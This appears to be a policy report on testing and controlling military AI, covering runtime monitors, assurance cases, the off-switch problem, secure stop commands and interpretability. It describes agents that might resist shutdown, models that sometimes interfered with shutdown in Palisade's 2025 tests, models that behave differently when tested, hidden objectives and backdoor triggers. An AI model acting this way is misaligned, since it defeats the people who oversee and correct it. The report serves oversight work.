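Testers can make it less likely that the system will recognize a test by building tests from recorded operations or by hiding test tasks among real ones. They can also run the same task with and without the signs of a test and compare the results. A difference would be good evidence of a problem, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that there is none, since the testers may have missed the sign that mattered.

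The manual that the Pentagon issued in December 2024 excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, until test procedures for them mature. As issued, it therefore did not cover the kind of agents that the Pentagon announced in June 2026.

### Watching the system in use

Since trials can't cover everything, engineers add a safeguard that works during operation, which the Department of Defense's guidebook calls runtime assurance. A small, predictable program called the monitor watches the AI system and can transfer control from it to a fallback controller. The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to analyse fully, and it does something safe, such as bringing a drone to a halt.

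For example, a drone that must not cross a border might fly at 20 metres per second and brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it would need 50 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 10 metres, and its measured position may be off by 5 metres. The monitor must therefore step in at least 65 metres before the border. If those figures are right, the drone will stop in time whatever the AI does, and engineers can show this without understanding the neural network.

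A monitor works well for limits that a simple program can check, such as position, speed and height, but much less well for deciding whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees. To check that decision, the monitor would need to recognise people and vehicles itself, so it would have the same weaknesses as the system it was supposed to guard. The guidebook says that defining the safe limits and checking them in real time is a significant challenge.

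The fallback has to be safe too. A drone programmed to land in uncertain situations may land among enemy troops or in a crowded street, and an air defence system that holds its fire leaves people undefended.

A monitor that catches the AI's failures can greatly reduce the amount of testing. If the AI completes 299 trials without failing, testers can conclude that it fails less than once in 100 uses. If the monitor then catches all of 299 failures that testers cause on purpose, they can conclude that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Together, these results put the rate of uncaught failures below 1 in 10,000. This takes about 600 trials instead of 29,956, although confidence falls from 95% to about 90%. The calculation holds only if the deliberate failures are like the real ones.

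It may be optimistic to assume that a monitor and the AI system it checks will fail independently. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs in 1986. Several versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A monitor and an AI system that share a position sensor have more in common than those programs did, and both may fail at once if an enemy jams the sensor.

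Monitoring can also reveal slow changes. A program can compare incoming images with the training data and raise an alarm when they begin to differ, as they might when winter comes. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers should support timely detection of this drift and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Such an alarm shows that conditions have changed, but not whether the system's answers are now wrong.

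Operational use can add to the number of trials, and under the guidebook, testing continues after fielding because many of the most serious failures are too rare to appear beforehand. But a use counts as a successful trial only if someone confirms that it went well. When a drone destroys a building behind enemy lines, for example, its owner may never find out who was inside.

### Testing again after a change

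A system's record of reliability applies only to the version that was in use at the time. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways the engineers did not intend, and according to the manual, training twice on the same data may produce two different models. New sensors, data feeds and threats can also make earlier results out of date. The manual requires program managers to set out in advance which events will trigger new tests.

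Some systems could keep learning in the field. The guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces, which might be sensible in a forest but useless in a desert. A test of such a system measures only how it behaves at that time. Most militaries would find it easier to freeze the model and release updates they can test.

Testing every update is expensive. A force that updates a model every month and wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 each time needs about 36,000 trials a year without a failure. Engineers can reduce the testing by separating critical software, such as flight control, from the rest, so that a change to a map display does not require new flight tests. This helps less when the neural network is the critical part.

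Testers can also compare the new version with the old one. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree. If the old version's failure rate has an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, and the two versions agree on all of 2,995 fresh inputs, the new version's failure rate is at most about 2 in 1,000, again with about 90% confidence. Testers don't need to know the right answer for each input, so they can use recorded field data. But the bound gets looser with every update, and the comparison suits a classifier better than a drone, whose actions affect what it sees next.

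### Taking the result to another state's equipment

When one state gives a tested model to another, the test results may not hold for the recipient. One reason is that a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. In an experiment for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the model to always choose the most probable next word, which should have produced the same answer every time, but they got 80 different answers.

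All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Later words depend on earlier ones, so a tiny difference at one point can change the rest of an answer.

The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so the answer to one user could depend on how busy the server was.

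The researchers rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, builds on the same fix.

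The 80 answers in the experiment varied because of server load, not different hardware, and were not necessarily mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab mentions only briefly that another chip or software version may give a different value, though a repeatable one. The fix would therefore let a tester reproduce a result on one machine, but would not guarantee the same result on an ally's. A rounding difference affects an image classifier's decision only when a score falls almost exactly on the threshold, but it has more chances to affect an agent that takes 50 steps in a row.

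Timing could matter more than rounding. Eurasia Review describes two allied drones running the same approved software, each of which must receive the result of a check before it passes on a sensor track. One drone's computer is hot or busy, so the result arrives after the deadline and the software uses its fallback. Waiting does little harm, but a badly designed fallback might pass on the track without the check. The article is an opinion piece about a possible risk and reports no failures.

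It proposes that NATO and AUKUS (the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States) replay the same mission inputs on each ally's equipment while varying the load, the power supply and the response times. The test would be whether the important limits held, even if the outputs were worded differently. For instance, an agent should never gain a permission because a check timed out.

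Ordinary differences between armed forces probably matter more than either of these effects. A recipient may use another camera, fight in another climate or give its operators less training, and each of these is a form of distribution shift. It may also compress the model to fit a smaller computer, and the Department of Defense's manual tells evaluators to account for such compression. The transferring state can share its test procedure and monitor design, but its failure rate applies only to its own equipment and conditions, so the recipient will have to establish a failure rate for itself.

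### Writing the assurance case

An assurance case brings this evidence together. It starts with a specific claim, for example that a drone will cross the border on fewer than one in 10,000 flights in open country. The engineers divide the claim into smaller ones that they can support separately. In the earlier example, they would have to show that the monitor reacts within half a second, that the position is never wrong by more than 5 metres, and that the drone can brake as hard as they assumed. They may support one of these claims with a calculation and another with flight trials.

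They must also look for "defeaters", facts that would make the argument fail. Jamming is one, because it could make the position wrong by far more than 5 metres. The engineers might answer it by adding a second means of navigation or by limiting the drone to places without jamming. If they can't answer it, they should say so in the case, and the commander who uses the drone should know.

A good case makes it easy to see which results a change has undermined. If the recipient fits weaker brakes, for example, the 65 metres are no longer enough. The method's weakness is that it requires a lot of judgement. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that assessing overall confidence in a case is difficult, and the people who write a case usually want the system approved. Independent review is therefore important, and a foreign government receiving the system may be a stricter reviewer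 than the office that paid for it.

### The dispute over safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and lowered its standards. They call this "safety revisionism". They compare the companies' practices with MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, which requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible, reduce the risk from those they can't eliminate, and judge the remaining risk against defined thresholds.

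Engineers use a scale called Safety Integrity Levels for safety functions such as emergency shutdowns. The lowest level allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 10. The highest allows no more than one in 10,000, which would take 29,956 trials without a failure to show by testing alone. In their safety frameworks, some AI companies instead make claims such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining a catastrophe.

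In conventional engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a threshold set by somebody else, for one application in one environment. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the targets, and that general benchmarks provide little evidence about a particular military task. They point out that aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general. They say the Pentagon made a similar mistake with Task Force Lima, set up to evaluate generative AI, which looked at capabilities instead of following established safety practice.

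Defenders of the companies' methods can reply that the older standards did not have to deal with software that might work around its own controls. A failure rate per demand makes sense for a valve that should close when told to, but less so for an agent that works around a loss of access. Judging whether that hazard is real requires finding out whether the model is capable of it, which capability evaluations try to do. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that combining such evaluations with systematic safety thinking can be useful. The evaluations then serve as evidence within a safety case and do not replace it.

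Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways, while the Department of Defense's guidebook recommends human performance as a baseline for judging autonomous systems. Both positions have merit. A flawed classifier can repeat the same mistake across a whole fleet, whereas an analyst who misreads an image makes only one. But a military that refuses to compare the machine with people cannot tell whether keeping it out of service would lead to more deaths or fewer.

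The critics' political argument is weaker than their engineering one. They want elected institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they rely on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis in the nuclear industry. But they also report that Starr grouped military organisations with autocratic governments, because both put the survival of the whole above preventing harm to individuals. Returning to military standards would therefore not by itself give the public a say in how much risk to accept.

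Their engineering complaint is largely right about any military system that enters service without a stated use and a stated threshold. It applies more to language-model agents, for which the 2024 manual offered no procedure, than to the Pentagon's current guidance on autonomous systems, which recommends hazard analysis, runtime monitors and assurance cases. Even with a shared standard, each government would have to decide what is safe enough. Two allies could agree that a drone strays less than once in 1,000 flights and still disagree about whether that is safe enough to fly it near a border.

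## Can a military AI system be kept open to correction and shutdown?

Testing can't rule out every failure, so armed forces also want to be able to stop a system that goes wrong. For a missile battery, that mostly takes well-designed switches and trained crews. A drone that has lost radio contact needs another safeguard, because its operators can't send it a command to stop. An agent that plans its own way to a goal might plan to avoid being stopped, because stopping it would keep it from reaching the goal.

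### What the rules require

The American principle that military AI should be "governable" dates from February 2020. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets more detailed rules. It requires a weapon to complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must break off or get further input from its operator before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI.

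These rules go further than an off switch, because reprogramming lets a military correct a weapon and keep using it. But the directive does not require that an operator be able to step in during every engagement. Weapons that allow this, which it calls "operator-supervised", are only one kind of autonomous weapon it covers. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon. An agent that defends a network therefore has to be governable, but the rule on breaking off an engagement does not apply to it.

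The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy similarly calls on states to have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The United States launched the declaration in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding.

The governable principle still applied in late 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the 2020 principles as the basis of the Pentagon's approach to "Responsible AI". The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy had added that Responsible AI means using models whose makers' usage policies do not restrict lawful military applications. This addition limits what a vendor may forbid but does not change the governable principle.

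The directive is less settled. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 text as the latest version. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and the wording may have changed since.

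Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, found that the previous revision, in 2023, did not radically change the 2012 policy. In June, Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law, so that a defence secretary could not rewrite them alone. The memorandum's published text does not mention the Political Declaration.

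NSPM-11 requires AI for national security to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action, and "steerable", meaning that they can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. The Council on Foreign Relations reads this as requiring AI that follows the commander's intent and that people can control when it drifts. The memorandum also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A military system therefore has to let some people correct it and prevent everyone else, including the vendor that built it, from doing so. A state that receives equipment from abroad may likewise worry that it contains a hidden switch.

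Written rules do not guarantee that anyone will monitor a military AI system for faults. GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some at an early stage. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, an off switch is of little use against a fault that develops slowly. By April 2026 the Pentagon had also not finished 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

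### Why a goal can conflict with an off switch

Soares and colleagues set out the theoretical problem in 2015. It arises whenever a system chooses the action that scores best against a goal and being switched off would lower the score, even if the system has nothing like a survival instinct.

Suppose an agent that repairs a military network scores 1 if it finishes the repair and 0 if its operator stops it first. The operator stops it one time in ten, so its average score is 0.9. If the stop command did not work, it would always score 1. An agent that chooses actions only by their expected score would therefore favour any available action that disabled the command, even though nobody programmed it to resist.

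The obvious remedy is to give the agent credit for stopping, but the amount is hard to set because only a credit of exactly 1 makes the agent indifferent to being stopped. With a credit of 0.5, the agent still does better if the operator never stops it. With 1.2, it does better if the operator stops it, so it has a reason to misbehave until that happens.

Soares and colleagues examined methods of this last type, which make the agent indifferent to the switch. Such an agent has no incentive to interfere with the switch or to maintain it. If the switch breaks and reporting the fault lowers the agent's score by even 0.01, the agent does better by leaving it broken. It also has no incentive to include a working switch in any other program it sets up. None of the proposals they studied met all of their conditions for corrigibility, and they left the problem open.

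The argument applies only loosely to today's language-model agents, which do not calculate an explicit score before each step. But developers train them partly by rewarding finished tasks, which could produce a similar tendency to keep going.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues suggested a different remedy in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their machine starts out unsure of what its operator wants, so an order to stop gives it useful information.

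A hypothetical drone has found an enemy rocket launcher parked beside a clinic. Its instructions leave unclear whether the commander would want to hit a launcher there. The drone's software estimates a 70% chance that the commander would want the strike, which would make it worth 10, and a 30% chance that the commander would want to spare the clinic, which would make it worth −20. The drone can strike, switch itself off, or wait for the operator, who knows what the commander wants.

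| Choice | If the commander wants the strike (70%) | If not (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the operator | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best because the operator allows the good strike and stops the bad one. This holds for other numbers too. If *u* is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), which is never less than 0 or the average of *u*. In this example, the drone's own objective therefore gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone.

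The result depends on the operator being right more often than the machine would be. If the operator gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, waiting is worth 6.35 on average, still far more than the 1 from striking immediately. But if the drone's software assigns a 99% probability to the commander wanting the strike, an immediate strike is worth 9.7 on average and waiting only about 9.4. A very confident machine therefore scores better by ignoring a slightly fallible operator.

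That would be acceptable if the confidence were justified, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) showed that an error in how programmers describe the possible goals can remove the machine's reason to obey a stop command. If they left out the possibility that commanders care about clinics, for example, the drone would be sure of its goal and wrong. People most need the switch in such cases. The game shows why designers should keep a machine uncertain about what its operators want, but not how to make it uncertain about the right things.

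### How war changes the problem

In the game, the drone loses nothing by waiting and always gets the operator's answer, but in a war the launcher may drive away first. If nine in ten launchers would escape during the wait, waiting would be worth 0.7 on average, compared with 1 for striking at once. A military that still wants its weapons to wait has to impose that as a rule and accept that some targets will escape.

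According to NDTV, the revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

Even a shutdown switch that works perfectly is less effective on a fast weapon. If an air defence system carries out 30 engagements a minute and its operator needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and react, it will complete ten engagements before it stops. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that the operator be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and whether that is possible depends on both the engagement rate and the operator's reaction time. Engineers can do more about the engagement rate. A system that needs new approval after every three engagements can make at most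 three mistakes before someone checks, although it may also have to stop and wait for approval in the middle of a large attack.

Stopping a weapon may also let the enemy collect and study it. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone it had obtained. Iranian officials claimed to have taken control of it electronically, while American officials said it had malfunctioned.

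### When the enemy sends the stop command

An enemy that learns how to send a stop command can halt drone missions with little effort. Suppose that in 100 missions, commanders send a genuine stop command on two and the enemy sends a forged one on another eight. Drones that obey every stop command would break off ten missions, eight of them because of forged commands.

Cryptographic authentication, in which each command carries a code that only the rightful sender can produce, blocks most forged stop commands. If one forgery attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 100,000 missions would bring 2,000 genuine stop commands and only eight successful forgeries. The codes also have to expire after one use, or an enemy could record a genuine command and send it again.

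But authentication makes genuine commands less dependable. If one crew in 20 has outdated codes, 100 of the 2,000 genuine commands would fail, and those drones would fly on against their own side's orders. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had not loaded its codes for one kind of friend-or-foe query, and a crew could just as easily forget to load the codes for a stop command. Whether 100 ignored orders are worse than thousands of forged ones depends on the weapon. A military might let a supply vehicle obey any stop command it receives, but require a valid code before a missile interceptor shuts down.

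Reliable shutdown also depends on which part of the system checks the code. A simple program can compare codes without using any information about the mission. If engineers instead let the AI judge whether a stop command is plausible, the AI could reject a genuine one because it conflicts with the task, and operators would struggle to tell that mistake from justified caution.

A military can also design a weapon to need regular permission to continue and to stop when that permission runs out. Jamming then cannot keep a dangerous weapon running, as it could by blocking an order to stop. But an enemy can halt the weapon by jamming the permission signal, without forging a stop order.

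### A drone that loses its link

These problems arise together when an armed drone loses contact after its operator has approved a target. The drone can continue with the strike, loiter while trying to regain contact, return to base, or disable itself. Its owner has to choose among these options before take-off, without knowing why the link will fail.

In this simplified example, a drone is on its way to strike an ammunition depot. The strike is worth 10, the drone is worth 5, and a strike that the operator would have called off counts as a loss of 100. Operators call off one in 20 approved strikes on depots. Moving vehicles are riskier targets because people may get in or out, and operators call off one in five of those strikes. If the drone loses its link to the operator, it can loiter for ten minutes, with a 5% chance of being shot down. The link comes back within that time in 60% of cases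 when hills have blocked the signal, but in only 10% when the enemy is jamming it. If it comes back, the operator can decide whether to strike. The example assumes that the drone otherwise gets home safely.

| Response | Depot, hills in the way | Depot, jamming | Moving vehicle, jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4.5 | 4.5 | −12 |
| Loiter, then return | 5.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Return at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
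| Self-disable | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Loitering is best when the link is likely to come back. Under jamming, continuing the strike looks better for the depot but much worse for the vehicle, because the approval to strike the vehicle is more likely to be out of date. Continuing is better than returning at once only if operators would call off fewer than about one strike in 11.

These results depend on values that people have to choose. If a wrongful strike is valued at −200 instead of −100, continuing to the depot is worth −0.5, so the drone should not continue. The enemy will also adapt. A jammer protects every target near it if drones always turn back when jammed, but if they always continue, the enemy can use jamming to stop their owner from recalling them.

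Self-disabling scores worse than returning at once in every column, but the scores are for a drone that can find its way home. Suppose the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, and the drone has an even chance of coming down intact on enemy ground. If its software and codes would be worth 30 to the enemy, the average loss from trying to return is 17.5, compared with 5 if the drone disables itself and comes down where there are no people.

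The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not prescribe any of these responses. It counts "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, but a weapon that loses its link has to break off only if it can't complete the engagement within the intended time and area. In practice, the commander limits what a drone may do out of contact by setting those bounds. A ten-minute limit on the approval would prevent the drone from continuing in most cases of jamming, while a two-hour limit would allow it to attack a target that nobody had looked at since the approval.

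### Engineered stops and capable agents

Militaries have long built dependable ways to stop their weapons. In 1944 the American submarine Tang sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it. Many torpedoes now carry a device that shuts them down if they turn too far towards the vessel that fired them. Missile test ranges use separate radio receivers that can destroy a missile in flight if it leaves its safe corridor. Time limits, geographical limits and the runtime monitors described earlier work on the same principle.

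Such stops work because they are simple and separate from whatever steers the weapon. A torpedo does not plan, so it cannot devise a way around its cut-off. Testers can trigger the device thousands of times and count the failures, and it works the same way whether the guidance system is a gyroscope or a neural network. Much of what militaries now call autonomy needs only this kind of stop. The remaining problems, such as jamming and missing codes, are serious, but engineers know how to work on them.

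An agent on a computer network is harder to stop because its work is spread out. It may have changed settings on several machines and started other programs, some of which will keep running after the agent has stopped. A sudden halt could also leave a network half repaired. Ordinary engineering helps here as well. Administrators can give the agent passwords that expire, keep the controls on machines it has no permission to change, record its actions so people can reverse them, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. These measures do not make an agent cooperate with correction or shutdown, but they limit the damage it can do if it resists.

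Nobody has a proven method for making an AI system accept correction. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, some language models always allowed shutdown, while others sometimes interfered with it to finish their tasks, in some cases even when explicitly told to allow it. The tests were artificial and newer models may behave differently, but the results show that developers could not yet assume a model would accept correction.

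Training can make a model accept correction more often, but it is hard to show that the model will do so in situations the training did not cover. A model that can detect when it is being tested may be more compliant in trials than in use. An agent may also reliably obey a stop command but fail at subtler parts of corrigibility, such as telling its operator that a safeguard has broken.

This makes one of the two requirements in the White House memorandum much harder to meet than the other. A contractor can largely meet the controllability requirement with monitors, expiring permissions and tested switches. Steerability concerns the system's internal behaviour, and no contractor can yet demonstrate it in a capable agent to the standard that engineers expect of a torpedo's cut-off. Commanders who use such agents in the meantime have reason to give them only access they can withdraw without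 the agent's cooperation.

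## What can interpretability show an operator, a tester or a foreign inspector?

Nobody can yet prove that a capable agent will accept correction, so it makes sense to look inside the agent for what drives its behavior. How much people need to learn depends on their job. An operator may have seconds to decide whether to trust one output. A tester has weeks and can examine the model's internals. A foreign inspector wants to know how another government's system will behave, but that government has good reasons to restrict access to it.

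### Explanations for the operator

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. One way to make it is to cover a small patch at a time and record how far the model's score falls. If covering a vehicle's gun barrel lowers the score for "tank" from 0.9 to 0.3, the barrel appears bright on the map. If covering the snow behind the vehicle lowers the score as much, the operator has reason to doubt the answer. The map shows which parts of the image mattered but not how the model used them. If a truck is highlighted, the operator can't tell from the map whether the model responded to the truck's shape, its paint or a shadow across it.

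A confidence estimate is a number attached to the answer, such as 90%. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the answers marked 90% are right. Engineers check calibration on test data, so it may not hold under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in the data. A classifier tested in clear weather may be right only 60% of the time in fog and still display 90%.

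A written explanation is the easiest kind to read because it gives reasons in ordinary language, for example that a vehicle is probably a launcher because it has eight wheels and long tubes. But a language model produces its explanation the way it produces any other text, so it can give plausible reasons that don't describe the computation that led to the answer.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Its aim, according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, was AI that users can understand, and trust to the right degree. DARPA assumed at the outset that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain. Some teams therefore built simpler models, others trained neural networks to produce explanations, and others experimented on finished models, without looking inside them, to work out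 roughly what rules they followed.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide presentation by Turek, the programme's manager, reports on user studies with about 12,700 people. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked unsupervised. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for them to need help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. Letting users advise the system raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved.

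The slides do not include the size of these effects, and the only evaluation they cite for them dates from May 2019, midway through the programme. They include firmer numbers for a different use, a method called Guided Zoom. Software compares the part of an image behind a decision with the evidence the model relied on in training, and can then correct the answer without an operator. On a set of aircraft pictures, this raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9%, removing about one error in nine.

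One of DARPA's contractors came to think that explanations must be "highly tailored to their scenario" (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). This makes explanations harder to share than test protocols, because a display that helps one army's image analysts might not help another army's drone pilots.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Later experiments mostly find that explanations raise trust or reliance more than they raise accuracy. The one closest to the military is *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). Marusich works at the US Army's research laboratory. In the experiment, 320 people recruited online judged whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw a written explanation, which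 was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

None of the explanations meaningfully changed accuracy. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that much of this extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

Explanations can lead operators to rely more on a fairly accurate system without becoming more accurate themselves. Suppose a system that chooses between "hostile" and "civilian" is right 70% of the time. Without explanations, its operators accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 85% and 72%. In both cases, the operators make the right choice about 68% of the time.

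| Share of all decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Operator ends up right | 68% | 68% |
| Operator accepts a wrong answer | 18% | 22% |
| Operator rejects a right answer | 14% | 10% |

With explanations, operators are as accurate as before, but they accept more of the system's wrong answers and reject fewer of its right ones. The explanations have made things worse if accepting a wrong answer usually means firing on a bus and rejecting a right one means letting a launcher escape.

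The participants were not soldiers and nobody's life depended on their answers, but another study found a similar result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting all its answers.

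Explanations can raise users' trust in an AI without showing that the trust is deserved. Participants in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) gave an AI that checks software an average trust score of 3.99 out of 5 when it explained itself fully and 3.41 when it did not. Such scores prove little, because Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most of a chess assistant's explanations made users more satisfied whether or not the explanations were correct. Yet much of the evidence consists of scores like these. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI* (2025), 60 measured trust by survey or questionnaire. A defence ministry that buys an explanation tool because its operators like it may therefore be buying one that gives them misplaced confidence.

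*AI Knows Best* (2025), however, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong, which agrees with DARPA's finding. The effect may depend on whether the user can check the explanation against something else. An operator can see that a saliency map highlights a snowbank, but a paragraph on why a student will probably fail only rearranges the facts already on the screen to support one conclusion. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, so that they don't reinforce excessive trust.

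Simpler information may work at least as well as explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which individual explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing the AI's confidence scores. Marusich and colleagues found in 2024 that showing people the AI's uncertainty led to better decisions than showing its prediction alone.

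An operator can also learn how well engineers have tested the system. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. The cadets then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to a comparison group of 702 young people with some university education.

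The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials the researchers analysed, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45%. Rejecting correct advice can also be fatal. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the airliner down.

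The researchers think training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they can't show it. The comparison group took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and was much worse at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds. But the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. For an army with a limited budget, giving a plain statement of what the tests found to operators who understand it seems a better use of money than providing a written justification of each output.

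### How testers look inside a model

A neural network turns an image or a sentence into a series of long lists of numbers before it reaches an answer. Each list is an internal state, which a tester who has the model can record.

A probe is a small classifier that the tester trains on recordings of a model's internal states. To find out whether a vehicle classifier registers snow, the tester records its internal states for 1,000 snowy pictures and 1,000 others, then trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the internal states contain information about snow.

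A probe finds only what the tester thought to look for. Researchers therefore also let software search for recurring patterns, called learned features. The software describes each internal state *h* as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a pattern and each *a* is its strength. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. The tester tries to name a pattern, perhaps as "snow" or "gun barrel", by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The sum is only approximate, so it misses some of what the model does. Some patterns also have no obvious name.

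Probes and learned features reveal correlations. Suppose most of the enemy vehicles in the training pictures stood in snow, and two classifiers both pass their trials. A probe finds snow in the internal states of both, but only one uses it as evidence of an enemy. To tell which one, the tester has to remove the snow pattern from the internal state, leave everything else alone, and let the model finish. If the score for "enemy vehicle" drops from 0.95 to 0.40, snow was a cause of the answer, and the classifier will probably miss enemy vehicles in a desert. If the score stays at 0.95, the snow did not matter for that picture.

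An intervention can mislead, though. It may push the model into a state that no real input would produce, or another part of the model may compensate for what the tester removed.

Work of this kind has already caught deliberate sabotage. An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, which makes a classifier fail whenever a certain trigger appears, such as a coloured patch. A tool from DARPA's programme let people generate altered images, guess the trigger from them, and test the guess. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detectors. The work also showed that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so a third party could exploit a backdoor that somebody else had planted. A state that receives a model from abroad could use such a tool to check it for backdoors.

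Results on language models have improved since. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active, and the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with the ones for California, it answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model had worked out the state before naming the capital. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

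In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The successful teams also used the training data and clever questioning, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

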